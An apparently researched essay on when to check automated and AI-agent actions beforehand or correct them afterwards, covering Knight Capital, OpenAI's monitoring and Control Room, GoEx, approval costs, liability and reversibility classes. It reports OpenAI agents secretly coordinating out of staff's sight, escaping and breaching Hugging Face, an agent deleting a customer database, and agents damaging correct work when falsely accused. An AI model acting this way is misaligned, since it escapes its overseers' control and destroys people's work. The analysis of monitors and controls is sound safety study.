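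Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty software, but it didn't compare the orders coming out with the orders going in. Another part of its system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but never passed this on. A simple rule against trading more shares for an order than the customer asked for could have stopped the fault almost immediately.

The staged installation didn't help either. Knight put the code on its servers over several days, but the orders that would use it arrived only when the trading programme opened, so in effect Knight released it all at once. Besides, it took only 212 orders to cause the loss. A gradual release limits how many cases a fault reaches, but the organisation also needs a cap on what the system can do in each case.

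The SEC notes that a second person checking the installation could have averted the whole event. That check would have taken very little effort, but it is hard to know in advance which of a thousand routine tasks to check twice. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone predicting the fault, whether it was a missed server, a bad formula or a typing error.

The same limits suit AI agents because they depend only on what the system does. The shop's payment software could count refunds against orders even if nobody understood the agent's reasoning. But Knight's fault was unusually easy to count because it repeated one kind of action. An agent can also do harm through a series of different actions, each normal in size and number.

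### The market access rule

Knight's failure violated a rule already in force, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to control the risks of that access, and most of its specific controls apply before an order reaches the market.

| What the rule requires | When it acts | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
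| Blocking orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, for each customer and for the whole firm | Before the order | Limits for some trading groups, but no automatic limit for the firm |
| Blocking orders that are wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates | Before the order | Checks on incoming orders, but inadequate ones on those going out |
| Immediate reports of completed trades to the firm's surveillance staff | After the trade | A monitor that relied on people to spot problems |
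| A review of the controls at least once a year, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive | After the event, as a check on the controls themselves | Reviews that overlooked the faulty software, and a defective certificate |

The capital limit is a preventive control for any order it blocks. When a fault has already produced thousands of bad trades, the limit also mitigates the damage by capping the total. The rule can require brokers to block orders that would exceed the limit because their software can add up their positions before sending each order. PMON did not meet this requirement. It could show that Knight had exceeded a limit, but it could not stop the next order.

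Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the controls and confirmed each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not look for others that could send wrong orders to the market.

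The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was far smaller than Knight's trading loss, which had already given the firm a strong reason to want better controls. A regulator can require a firm to have a limit, but someone still has to test whether the limit stops orders that exceed it.

### Noticing, deciding and stopping

The hours in the loss formula include the time needed to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the system. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show that most of that time can remain even with a good alarm.

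Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. OpenAI then extended its monitoring. One layer detects suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other AI models investigate whatever it flags. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring is estimated to add 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

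OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, and a replay can't test whether people would have responded in time.

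September's DNS breach did test that. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. But the training run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Unlike Knight, OpenAI had a working alarm and someone reading it, but it lost time in much the same way.

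In November OpenAI announced a central stop mechanism for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a model stops producing output no more than 35 seconds after the decision to stop its job. *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the same figure.

Each research job gets an identification number. The job sends this number with each request for a model's output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system marks its number as terminated, and after a short delay all its requests fail. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking at every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

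OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job without relying on the job's own code, which matters if an agent might ignore an instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that researchers often change the code for individual jobs, so OpenAI put the stop in the shared software that runs them. Control Room covers only research work, and OpenAI uses other systems to withdraw models from its public products.

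The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alarm within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. At the marketplace, an hour of wrong refunds costs $6,000, while 35 seconds cost about $58. The marketplace would therefore save far more by halving the time its staff take to decide than by making the stop instant.

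The rule about pausing settles in advance what happens if nobody is sure, so staff don't have to win an argument before they can act. OpenAI's September guidelines go further, The Indian Express reports, and propose that urgent alarms automatically pause a run while notifying the person on duty. False alarms will then interrupt some legitimate work, but for a training run the loss is usually just money and time, so pausing is a fairly easy choice.

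Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but it can't recall an email or a payment, and a program that an agent has already started on another computer may keep running. The marketplace would also need to cut off the payment software and cancel any refunds that haven't gone out yet.

If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, so every research job stops. Engineers call this design "fail-closed", and it makes sense where stopping is safer than continuing. For the city's housing benefit, the safe state is to keep paying families when the city halts the system that decides whose benefit to stop. If the same switch also halts the payments, families will miss their rent because of the safety measure.

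## When is it better to act first and correct afterwards?

A switch that halts a faulty system does harm if it also halts families' rent payments. Other checks do harm less visibly, by delaying or refusing things people need. Some writers on risk go further and argue that trying to prevent every error can leave people less safe than letting small errors happen and getting good at recovering from them.

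### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for acting first and correcting afterwards in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The book distinguishes "anticipation", which is predicting and preventing dangers, from "resilience", which is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. The essay *Carrying the Fire* illustrates the difference with medicines. Banning a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly produce a treatment for a new disease is a source of resilience.

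Whether anticipation or resilience works better depends on what people know. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* explains that anticipation requires people to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more of the resources that are useful whatever goes wrong, such as money, knowledge and capable organisations. According to the sociologist James Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, they should rely more on resilience.

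The online shop knows that its agent will sometimes pay the same refund twice, and the payment software can reject the second payment, so prevention is clearly right for that error. The shop also knows that the agent will misjudge some unusual complaints, but it has no rule that would catch those mistakes. Other failures are unforeseen. PocketOS could not have written a rule against its agent using a web-address token to delete the customer database, because its founder didn't know the token could do that. A backup in a separate account would still have helped.

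A cap on refunds per hour is partly prevention and partly correction. The shop has to set it in advance, but doesn't have to know why the agent might overpay.

In the book, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could grow into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. The disagreement is over how many dangers are of this kind.

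### Learning from errors

Wildavsky also argued that people learn what is dangerous, and what is useful, mostly by trying things. A rule that allows no trial until the result is guaranteed therefore also stops this learning. Wildavsky called such a policy "trial without error". In a letter with that title, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the recent accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor had refuted the thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

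A check can stop a lender from learning which of its refusals are mistakes. Suppose a lender's AI system refuses everyone with a score below 600. The lender would break even on a group of borrowers if 12% of them defaulted, but it doesn't know how many people just below 600 would default, because it has never lent to any. So it lends $500 each to 200 of them, chosen at random, and 12 (6%) default, which costs it at most $6,000. The true default rate for the group is probably between 3% and 10%, so the lender has been turning away good customers.

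The argument fails when a single trial can be ruinous. If each trial has a 1% chance of destroying the organisation, it has only about an even chance of surviving 69 of them (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), and once destroyed it can't use what it learned from the earlier trials. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, gives other conditions under which trial and error works badly. Errors may affect a very large area, have irreversible effects, come from too many possible sources for anyone to watch them all, or take years to become evident. Persuasive evidence of the harm done by the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate.

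Robodebt met two of these conditions. The government applied an untested method to hundreds of thousands of people, and some of the harm was permanent. Evidence of the error arrived fairly early, but officials didn't act on it. Trial and error depends on people being willing to learn. Short argues that Wildavsky was wrong to assume that short-term interests would make companies, and most other organisations, willing to do so.

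Short's other objection is about fairness. Wildavsky added up society's total benefits and harms but gave little attention to who received which. In the lending trial, the lender paid for what it learned, and 200 people got loans they would otherwise not have had. But if a city learned about the faults in its benefits system by wrongly stopping payments, the affected families would bear the losses.

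An organisation can often learn about a system without trying it on real cases. Morone and Woodhouse recommend testing actively to reduce uncertainty instead of waiting for experience, and limiting in advance the damage from problems that nobody can fully foresee. Early testing is easier with software than with pesticides, because a new system can run in parallel with staff, or on a copy of the data, before it affects anyone. But such tests miss some faults, including one that Amsterdam found in its welfare system only when it tried the system on live applications. A small, closely watched live trial is a reasonable compromise if the organisation can correct whatever goes wrong.

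### Fast recovery instead of rare failure

Web companies reached a similar view from experience. John Allspaw (2010), in *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, drew on work at the photo site Flickr and the online marketplace Etsy. MTTR is mean time to repair, MTBF is mean time between failures, and F is failure. Allspaw argued that because failures will happen anyway, preparing for them is at least as important as trying to prevent them. He compared a Jeep, which army crews can take apart and reassemble in under four minutes, with a Rolls-Royce, whose owner can accept a long and expensive repair because breakdowns are rare.

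The yearly cost of failures is roughly

n × (h × t + F),

where n is the number of failures, h the cost of each hour of disruption, t the hours until recovery, and F here stands for the permanent harm from each failure. Suppose disruption costs a company $1,000 an hour. It can release large updates a few times a year, after long testing, or small ones every day.

| Releases | Failures a year | Hours to recover | Cost of disruption | Total cost if F is $2,000 |
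|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and rare | 2 | 12 | $24,000 | $28,000 |
| Small and frequent | 24 | ¼ | $6,000 | $54,000 |

If failures cause no permanent harm, frequent releases are much cheaper even though they fail 12 times as often. They become more expensive when each failure causes more than about $820 of permanent harm, because faster recovery reduces t but not F. Allspaw made the same exception for failures that should never happen, such as those that accidentally lose data.

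The approach also depends on each change being small. Grafana Labs (2020), which sells monitoring software, contrasts its practice with that of online shops, which stop changing their software before the holidays to avoid breaking it. When a company releases updates constantly, each version differs little from the last and the developers know the code well, so they can find a fault quickly. Grafana Labs claims that the holidays are the most stable time of year for such companies. This is a supplier's account, not a measurement, but it fits DORA's explanation that slow approvals lead teams to release larger, riskier batches.

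The third assumption is that people will notice errors quickly. Thousands of people notice at once when a website goes down, but when an automated system wrongly refuses a loan, at most the applicant notices, so the error is likely to go uncorrected.

Allspaw's techniques, which include gradual releases and switches for turning off new features, suit the software that runs an AI agent. The shop can use both for a new version of its agent and can restore the old version within minutes, but this does not take back the refunds and emails the agent has already sent.

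In 2017 Allspaw added a correction to the post, saying that averaging recovery times makes no sense because incidents are not comparable and people can always argue about when one began. The same objection applies to a company that cites its average recovery time as evidence of safety. A company with nine five-minute outages and one lost database could still report a low average if staff gave up on the database after an hour.

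### Letting an agent act and judging the result

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the recovery-first idea to AI agents. People find it hard to predict what a program will do by reading it, but they can often tell quickly whether the result is what they wanted. With GoEx, short for Gorilla Execution Engine, the agent therefore acts first and the user then judges the outcome. Its safeguards are an undo function and "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can reach.

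When a user asks for a message on the workplace chat service Slack, for example, it works like this:

1. GoEx searches the request for the names of services. It finds "Slack", so it makes the user's Slack login available but not the login for the user's bank.
2. A language model writes the command, or picks one from a list that the developer has supplied.
3. GoEx runs the command inside an isolated container, and the message goes out.
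4. The user looks at the result and keeps it or asks to reverse it.
5. To reverse it, GoEx looks in a table that pairs actions with their opposites. If the table has no match, the language model writes an undo command.
6. GoEx records whether the undo worked, for future use.

The record in the last step is meant to keep the model from getting the same undo wrong twice. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee, and the first failure might involve something important. A developer who needs more certainty can restrict the agent to actions whose undo commands the developer has already checked.

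For databases, GoEx can either have the model write a reverse operation, which GoEx first tests on a small imitation of the database, or hold the transaction open until the user approves it. Holding it open makes the undo reliable but slows the database down, and other users may have to wait. For files, GoEx saves versions in Git and confines the agent to one folder.

Holding a transaction open is a form of prevention, like Cordon's shadow copies. GoEx can't undo a sent email, and its main protection against bad ones is also preventive, since the user can let the agent read emails but not send them. Less of GoEx therefore acts first and corrects afterwards than its description suggests.

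Patil and colleagues did not test whether people judge results better than proposals. They compare judging results to tasting a cake instead of checking its recipe, but concede that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report. Decisions about people are often more like the audit report. A letter refusing a benefit looks much the same whether the refusal is right or wrong, so the reviewer has to look at the income records behind it.

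### Later evidence on GoEx

Later experiments support the claim that effects are easier to judge than commands. Caper's judge wrongly blocked most harmless commands until it saw a report of what each command had done, and human reviewers approved fewer wrong actions when the screen explained the consequences. But both checks came before the action took effect, so while they are good evidence for showing people an action's result, they don't test whether it is better to carry out the action first. Patil and colleagues themselves suggest that software companies offer "dry runs", which preview an action's result without carrying it out.

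The evidence on undo is less favourable. Public reports contain few full recoveries by rollback, though people mostly report failures. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, looked at what agents can do in the first place. They listed 536 tools from 20 servers that use a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and classified each by how well its effects could be reversed. Most of the tools (333) only read information or otherwise changed nothing. This is how they labelled the other 203:

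| Can the effect be reversed? | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, exactly | 31 | 15% |
| Another action can offset it at a limited cost | 18 | 9% |
| Only with difficulty or a person's help | 39 | 19% |
| No | 115 | 57% |

These are draft labels, written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched. The review rated 67 as less reversible than the draft had and 6 as more reversible, partly because it often counted effects on outsiders that the draft had left out. The table also counts tools, not how often agents use them, so it would not show that an agent that edits files all day and sends one email a week does mostly reversible work.

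Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's work after someone else had changed the same material. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier version of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in all four, but left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action also deleted the row, but this loss would not show up in a test that only compared the database before and after, because the database had returned to its original state.

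Waiting for the final result also gives errors time to spread. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In the runs with numbered steps, the typical gap between the error and the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run. A user who looks only at the end has to undo everything the agent built on the mistake.

People can also be wrong about the result. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that have done a job correctly but are told they made a mistake. Some agents accept the accusation and damage good work while trying to fix it. Intercepting irreversible actions at that point reduced over-correction by about 72% across two models. An organisation that lets its agents act first may therefore still need to check each correction before the agent makes it.

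*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems built on similar ideas: SagaLLM, which plans an offsetting action for every step before a job begins, and STRATUS, in which a separate "undo agent" keeps a list of actions and reverses them if things get worse. Little is known about how well such systems recover. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found 27 that dealt with recovery. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds after the agent's information is corrupted, how much is lost, or what resources recovery takes.

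GoEx is a sensible design for files and databases that nobody else is changing, but a poor one for payments, messages and decisions about people.

### What checks cost

Because undo has weaknesses, checking first would always be better if checks had no drawbacks. But even a fast automated check adds some delay, and in experiments checks have wrongly blocked anywhere from under 1% to over a third of ordinary actions. When a check refers an action to a person, the work stops until that person answers.

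Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would happen by applying several approval policies to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing two standard sets of test tasks. One policy required approval only for the most severe actions, and another required it for any action that would change something. A third, the "session guard", also required approval before the agent sent anything to an unapproved destination after reading data.

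| Policy | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no interruption | Attack actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 312 of 770 | 9 of 29 |
| Any change | 1,895 | 118 of 770 | 18 of 29 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 119 of 770 | 29 of 29 |

The session guard caught every attack in this small sample, but it would have interrupted about 85% of the ordinary jobs that had gone well. Asking people only about severe actions would have avoided 43% of the interruptions but missed most of the attacks. Because the sample consisted of recordings, we can't tell from it how long people would have taken to answer or how often they would have refused.

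People also work around checks that interrupt them, as many Claude Code users did by turning off permission prompts. A milder check may therefore prevent more harm if people leave it on.

Checking first does the most harm when it delays something people urgently need. Suppose a city receives 1,000 new claims for housing benefit, 20 of them from households that aren't entitled to it. Checking a claim takes two weeks, and two weeks of benefit is €300. If the city starts paying immediately, checks in the meantime and never recovers the wrong payments, it loses 20 × €300, or €6,000. If it checks before paying, 980 entitled households wait two weeks for their money.

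In general, let q be the share of claims that are wrong, L the loss from paying a wrong one during the check, and d the harm that the delay does to a family with a proper claim. Paying first is better when

(1 − q)d > qL.

Here, paying first is better if d, the harm the delay does to the average family, is more than €6.12. A €50 late fee for one family in eight would exceed that, without counting anyone who goes hungry or loses a flat. This assumes that the later check is as good as one before payment and that the promise of immediate payment doesn't attract fraud. If wrong claims rose to 20%, d would have to exceed €75.

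The city may still choose to check first, because the €6,000 comes out of its budget and the late fees don't. The same bias toward its own budget can lead it to check too little before it stops a payment, since the saving goes to the city and the harm from a wrongful stop, like the late fees, falls on the family.

### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

The law faces the same choice. Under liability, a firm acts as it sees fit and pays if it harms someone. Under regulation, it must take certain precautions whether or not any harm follows. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine which gives firms more incentive to be careful. Liability is enough in the ideal case, where a firm expects to pay for all the harm it does and so spends on precautions until an extra dollar would prevent less than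 a dollar of harm.

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If the firm does, liability lets it choose the best precautions, while a regulator with less information may demand the wrong ones. The shop knows its customers and its refund policy far better than any official does. But it may know little about the AI model it rents, and its supplier may know little about refunds. A regulator that receives incident reports from hundreds of shops could recognise a fault that each shop has seen only once.

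Liability also works badly if the firm couldn't pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20,000. A $100,000 safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the start-up only $10,000, so the start-up won't buy it unless someone requires it to. A law could instead require the start-up to insure against the full $50 million, which would help if the insurer charged less to firms with the safeguard.

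The firm may also escape a lawsuit. If a wrongful account closure costs a customer $300 in gift cards, and 1 customer in 20 obtains full compensation, the firm expects to pay $15 per wrongful closure. It then has no financial reason to buy a check that costs $50 for each closure prevented, even though each one prevented would save a customer $300. Automation makes lawsuits easier to escape, because people may not know that a decision was automated or be able to prove that it was wrong.

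The last factor is administrative cost. Courts mostly act only after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator also has to inspect careful firms. This usually favours liability, but less so for the small, repeated errors typical of automation. If a pricing fault overcharges 100,000 customers by $20 each, the total is $2 million, yet no individual claim is worth a lawyer's fee. A class action or a single order from a regulator could settle all the claims together.

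Shavell concluded that knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, that firms' inability to pay and their chances of escaping suit favour regulation, and that using both often makes sense. The two factors favouring regulation seem especially important for firms using AI. If a wealthy company's agent does obvious, expensive damage to a business customer, the company will probably face a claim it can pay, so it needs little supervision. But a company whose system wrongly refuses thousands of people a small sum will probably hear from almost none of them.

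### The incentive not to look

Shavell assumes that one side knows more about the risk, but the threat of a lawsuit can change how much a firm tries to find out. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this threat discourages developers of the most advanced AI models from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. Society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

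The shop has a smaller version of the same problem. If it audits 200 refused refunds and finds that 30 were wrong, it has created evidence that a customer's lawyer could use. It already had a reason not to look for these errors, because they save it money, and the legal risk gives it another.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless defends liability as a partial solution, and prefers negligence to the alternatives. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Ramakrishnan thinks a flexible standard of care is better suited to general-purpose models, which can do work as varied as writing software, advising patients and negotiating contracts. Negligence also takes more account of the benefits that models bring to other people. Some proposed changes would make it harder for developers to escape liability.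 For example, if a model behaved in a way closely resembling a crime, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless.

Strict liability would give a firm less reason to avoid learning about a danger, since it would have to pay whether or not it had known. But some reason would remain, because records of an investigation could help a victim prove that the model caused the injury.

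Wildavsky also preferred negligence, but for a different reason. According to Short, Wildavsky thought the older law of injuries encouraged resilience because it fitted the remedy to the harm in each case. In his view, strict liability had made the law work like regulation, and the fear of lawsuits led doctors to order unnecessary tests and companies to withhold new products. Short replies that the older law was often callous, and that liability has not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that take a long time to appear. Martin Katzman, reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the Cato Institute's *Book Reviews*, was surprised that Wildavsky was so critical of the courts, since compensation after an accident is itself a form of resilience and may make people more willing to accept a new technology.

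Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance to counter developers' incentive not to look for risks. Government bodies or neutral experts would make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. Wildavsky's reasoning suggests the objection that nobody can list the harms a general-purpose system will do, so the regulator will write rules against the wrong ones, and firms will spend money complying that they could have kept for emergencies.

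That is a strong objection to detailed rules about what a model may do, but a much weaker one to a duty to investigate. A regulator doesn't need to predict what a firm will find in order to require it to test its system, record incidents and let an outsider see the results. The information also helps the firm recover when something unexpected happens. However, the duty would improve the firm's incentives only if someone checked the quality of the investigation. New York City's law on auditing hiring tools shows how weak such enforcement can be.

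## How can an organisation decide which actions to check?

Regulation leaves most everyday choices about checks to the organisation. The online shop's agent can take dozens of actions, and a check that is worth its cost for one action can be a waste of money for another. The shop can compare what a check saves with what it costs, but some harms don't fit that comparison and need separate treatment.

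### The loss from an unchecked error

Suppose the agent takes a wrong action and nothing stops it. Let H be the harm if nobody ever corrects it, d the chance that someone notices, r the share of the harm the shop can then recover, and C the cost of the repair. If someone notices, the shop pays for the repair and is left with the harm it couldn't recover, (1 − r)H + C. If nobody notices, the loss is H. The average loss is therefore

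L = d[(1 − r)H + C] + (1 − d)H,

which is the same as H − d(rH − C). The second version shows that correction is worth d(rH − C), so its value depends on detection as much as on recovery. If nobody ever notices such errors, L equals H, even for an action that one click could undo.

### When a check pays

Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, s the share of wrong actions that the check stops, c the cost of each check, f the share of proper actions it blocks and b the cost of a false block. Without the check, the expected loss per action is pL. With it, the expected cost is

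c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fb.

The three terms are the check itself, the misses and the false blocks. The check pays when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to

psL > c + (1 − p)fb.

Manufacturers have long had a simpler version of this rule. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 that a factory should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything at a tipping point based on the cost of inspecting one part. If a check catches every error and never blocks a proper action, the rule above simplifies to checking everything when p is greater than c/L. It is all or nothing because every part from a stable process carries the same risk. The risk varies among an agent's actions, so the shop has to apply the rule to each type of action separately.

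Here are two of the agent's actions. The automated check stops 89% of wrong actions and blocks 0.4% of proper ones, rates taken from Anthropic's tests on coding commands. All the other inputs are invented.

| | Closing a business customer's account | Paying a $50 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are wrong (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm if never corrected (H) | $20,000 | $50 |
| Chance that someone notices (d) | 80% | 100% |
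| Share then recoverable (r) | 90% | 100% |
| Cost of repair (C) | $1,000 | $5 |
| Average loss from an error (L) | $6,400 | $5 |
| What the automated check saves per action | $5.70 | $0.04 |
| What it costs, at $0.05 a check and $10 a false block | $0.09 | $0.09 |

The automated check is clearly worthwhile for closures. It would still save more than it costs if only 1 closure in 60,000 were wrong, so the shop doesn't need a precise error rate to decide. For refunds, the check costs twice what it saves.

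The result for refunds depends on the shop noticing every wrong one. That is unlikely, because a customer who wrongly receives $50 has no reason to report it. If the shop noticed fewer than about 89% of its wrong refunds, the automated check would save money. If it noticed 50%, the average loss from a wrong refund would be $27.50, and the check would save about $0.24 per refund.

Human review is more expensive. Suppose a manager's review of a closure costs $2. If the manager catches 13.6% of wrong closures, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, each review saves $0.87 on average, which is less than it costs. If the manager catches half, each review saves $3.20 and is worth the cost, provided that mistakenly blocking correct closures costs less than $1.20 per review.

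### A second check, or a gentler action

Those figures for the manager assume no automated check. With one, only about 0.11 wrong closures per 1,000 reach the manager. Catching half of them saves 0.00011 × 0.5 × $6,400, or $0.35 per review, far less than $2. If the manager tends to miss the same errors as the software, the saving is smaller still. With the other inputs unchanged, human review after the automated check saves more than it costs only for accounts where a wrongful closure would do more than about $127,000 of harm.

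The shop could also change the action, for example by having the agent suspend business accounts and keep their data instead of closing them. Suppose a wrongful suspension does $3,000 of harm if nobody corrects it, and the shop notices 95% of wrongful suspensions and can recover 90% of the harm from each for $200. The average loss from an error then falls from $6,400 to $625. Without a check, suspension has an expected loss of $0.63 per action, compared with $0.79 for closure with the automated check, including the cost of the check. It therefore makes sense to look for a less harmful version of an action before paying to check the original.

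Sometimes there isn't enough time for every review that would save more than it costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a reviewer with time for k cases should take the k with the largest expected saving, and that each extra review saves no more than the one before. The most serious case doesn't always offer the largest saving. Suppose a type of $900 refund is wrong 2% of the time and the shop never recovers the money. The expected loss is $18 per refund, compared with $6.40 per account closure, so a manager who is equally good at spotting both errors should review the refund first.

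### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses average rates, but errors with a shared cause come in bursts. A misread policy can produce no errors for a year and then 500 in a day, and each repair then costs more because staff can't keep up. The catch rate can also be wrong if the agent and the check misinterpret the same thing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, proposes a way to measure this overlap. Suppose the agent gets 1 action in 100 wrong, and the check misses 11% of errors planted by somebody else. If the two fail independently, errors will get through in 0.11% of all actions. If an audit finds 0.5% instead, errors are getting through about 4.5 times as often as expected, and the check is catching only half of the agent's own errors. The framework reports no experiment, so it gives no typical ratio of actual to expected errors.

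A fault can also affect several agents at once. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that several large American financial firms each have a shared platform where their teams build agents. If a platform's template for access permissions is too broad, every agent built on that platform has the same fault, and assessing each agent separately won't reveal it.

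Agents often build on their earlier work, whereas the rule treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If a is that share, k the cost of a review, h the basic harm per unreviewed action and β the strength of the effect, the cost per action is

(1 − a)k + ah(1 + βa).

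When β is zero, meaning errors don't spread, the best policy is again to review every action or none. When errors do spread, it can be best to review some actions even though a review costs more than the basic harm it prevents. In one worked example, where the basic harm is a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That figure depends on an assumed value of β, which few organisations could estimate.

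Averages are also a poor guide to losses an organisation couldn't survive. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50 per action, so under the rule a $60 check isn't worth buying. But a company that takes 100,000 such actions a year has almost a 10% chance each year of losing $50 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it should first decide how much risk of ruin it will accept, and then look for the cheapest controls that keep the risk below that level.

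H should include everyone's losses, not just the shop's. If the shop counts only the $500 of business it would lose by wrongly closing an account, a manager who catches half of the errors seems to save $0.25 per review instead of $3.20. The shop would also have no financial reason to repair the damage, because it would spend $1,000 to recover $450 for itself. Some harms shouldn't be priced at all. A city can't justify refusing people benefits because of their ethnicity by showing that a check would cost more than the refusals.

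*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes combining fixed limits with a calculation of costs. It derives a rule for human review much like the one for the city's uncertain cases, but applies it to software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software has to pass a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a payment recorded as a receipt, before it may process anything automatically. A good average can't make up for failing one of these limits. A system that scores 100% on nine measures and zero on the tenth averages 90%, more than one that scores 85% on all ten, but it is useless if the tenth measure is whether the money goes to the right person. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether such limits reduce harm.

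Canada's impact assessment has a similar problem, because its total score can hide an extreme answer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives a system up to 169 risk points, of which 52 come from the questions on impact, including how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. In principle, a system with all 52 and no other points would score 31% and fall in Level II, where a computer may decide alone, though a real system would collect some points elsewhere.

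### Reversibility Classes

The shop will often not know H, r or C for a new tool, but it may still know whether anyone can undo what the tool does. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools this way. They sort actions into five Reversibility Classes and suggest a default policy for each. The examples here are from the shop.

| Class | Meaning | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Looking up an order |
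| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Editing an unpublished product page |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Giving a supplier access to the stock system |
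| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation | Sending an email to a customer |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. If the agent wrongly cuts a price on a shop's live website, the shop's records may contain the old price and the agent may be able to restore it. But if a customer has already bought the item, the agent can't undo the change exactly, because an outsider has acted on it.

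An unfamiliar tool counts as R4 until someone classifies it. An organisation can lower a tool's class by saving a copy of the state before each action, but if the copy fails, the original class applies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat takes the opposite approach to missing information. It tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which one applies, which makes a poorly understood system look safer than it is.

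Even a well-defined undo can destroy other people's work. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a file erased a colleague's edits. In another, using Git, the agent saved a version and then a colleague saved another. The undo command undid the colleague's save instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

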